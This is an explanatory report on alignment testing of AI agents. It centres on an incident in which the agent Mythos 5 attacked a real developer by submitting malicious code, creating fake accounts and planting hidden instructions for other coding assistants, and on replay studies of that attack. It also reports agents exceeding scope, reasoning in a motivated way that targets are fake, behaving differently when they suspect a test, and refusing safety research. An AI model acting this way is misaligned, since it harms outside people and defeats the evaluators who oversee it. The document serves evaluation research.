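Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles. Many of Astra's runs ended when it couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so the CAPTCHA's difficulty is one of the perturbations, even if the tester doesn't think of it as one. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its one-million-token memory before the test ended.

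These rates come from scenarios written to produce the behavior, so they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Opus 5.5 had a rate of zero in 300 runs, but its true rate on these scenarios could still be about 1% if the runs were independent. If the three runs of each scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 100 independent results, and the true rate could be about 3%. As with prompts, running 500 scenarios once each would give a more precise average than running 100 scenarios five times each.

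Small changes of wording can greatly affect how often an agent misbehaves. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The software always replied automatically that Astra should proceed using its best judgment, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. That reply is a common default in agent tests. A tester who varied it, such as by having the user say no, might measure a very different attack rate.

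It is unclear whether models write better test scenarios than people. Souly and colleagues also designed some scenarios by hand, without the opening summary, and Astra misbehaved in those too. They warn against comparing the rates, because they had revised and selected the handwritten scenarios for high rates of misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the simulation lacked some later improvements. A fair comparison would give people and models the same budget and test their scenarios on a model that neither had used for selection. It should also include random combinations of the same elements, because the auditor's scenarios may work mainly by giving a capable agent a very hard task.

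An audit can also find no failures. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do safety-related research. A run that ends in a refusal provides little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the research if it had agreed to do it.

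### Replaying an attack on a real developer

AISI built these scenarios after a real attack. In July 2026, it was testing agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had not designed the test to look for attacks on outsiders. According to its *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

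eSecurityPlanet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one among the other 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

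Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack with changes to find out what had driven it. When the record of a long task grows too long for a model to read at once, the software has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its commands.

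Mythos 5's own summary had described the real people as "personas", so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, chosen at random, with 25 runs at each of nine levels from none to all 16. The clarifications included the following:

- The agent was on the live public internet.
- The maintainer's account was older than the exercise.
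- The agent had found the project only through a keyword search, and the task never mentioned it.
- The maintainer was outside the authorized targets.
- Nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.
- The attack would affect real people.

None of this made a measurable difference to what Mythos 5 did. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A sample of that size rules out a large effect, but the true stopping rate could still be as high as 11%. AISI counts preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these runs did not include a new attack.

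When the researchers paused the task and questioned the model, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A written test would therefore have shown that the model understood the rules. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. That result depends partly on which question is asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

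When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This direct instruction prevented most attacks, whereas 16 facts about the target had no visible effect. This fits the result for Astra, where one sentence about scope also prevented most attacks.

The replay may understate the effect of the added facts, because the edited summary still contained Mythos 5's own plan of attack, including the prepared malicious files and a list of next steps. The experiment therefore tests whether new information can stop a plan already under way. It would be useful to remove the plan and keep the facts, or to add the facts hours earlier, before the agent had settled on this route.

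The replays also show how an early mistake can compound. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. New evidence doesn't explain this change. Another model reviewed the command outputs and found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a connection in one, and no evidence either way in six.

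Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to support its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favoring the same conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training process.

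Starting from a late point saved AISI from waiting for the agent to get that far again, much as splitting does. But the replay rate applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so a tester would have to multiply it by the chance of getting there to find the overall rate of such attacks. Other models that started from the same summary often stopped. Across ten models, 42% of 2,250 runs continued the attack, and Opus 5.5 never did.

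### When the model suspects a test

AISI says testing whether a model will misbehave is significantly harder than testing what it can do. One reason is that the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test, and an artificial perturbation can reveal that it is a test. If the model thinks the people and computers are fake, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, and the test will overestimate the danger. The test will underestimate the danger if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing its honesty or obedience.

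Judging by their written reasoning, the models often had both suspicions in AISI's 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less.

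The effect on a measured rate can be large. If a share a of runs makes the model suspicious, then

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not).

If a model recognizes an alignment test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a measured attack rate of 1% means that it attacks 10% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test. For Astra, the measured rate could instead be higher than the rate when it isn't suspicious. AISI measured an overall attack rate of 32%, which would result if Astra attacked in 35% of the runs in which it called the results fake and in 5% of the rest, but also if its suspicion had no effect.

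Comparing runs in which the model suspected a simulation with other runs doesn't establish whether suspicion leads to attacks, because a model that has already decided to attack may look for reasons to call its target fake. Souly and colleagues found some signs of this. Astra noticed a real bug in one simulated CAPTCHA, but it also miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and concluded that the fingerprint was synthetic. It often described the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a single run.

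The July attack is the strongest reason not to excuse an agent because it says its target is simulated, since Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figure that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, where the work was real. They recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says nothing around it is real.

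Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Opus 5.5's perfect record in the replays is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it showed more awareness of a possible alignment test than earlier Anthropic models did.

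Testers have tried to make the simulations more convincing. Souly and colleagues gave the auditor simple tools for tasks it often got wrong, such as computing file fingerprints, and warned it about its usual mistakes. They also told it to watch for signs that the agent had noticed an error, then go back and replace the faulty result. Starting from a summary helps too, because the auditor doesn't have to simulate many hours of earlier work. In most runs, Astra still called the simulated results fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results.

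Going back to fix errors removes the branches in which the agent noticed something wrong, so the remaining runs are no longer a random sample of what the agent would do. A tester who wants a failure rate should at least record how often this happened and how the agent was behaving at the time.

The most realistic test would connect the agent to the real internet, which is how Mythos 5 reached a real developer in July. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer connects agents to the internet by default in its hacking tests.
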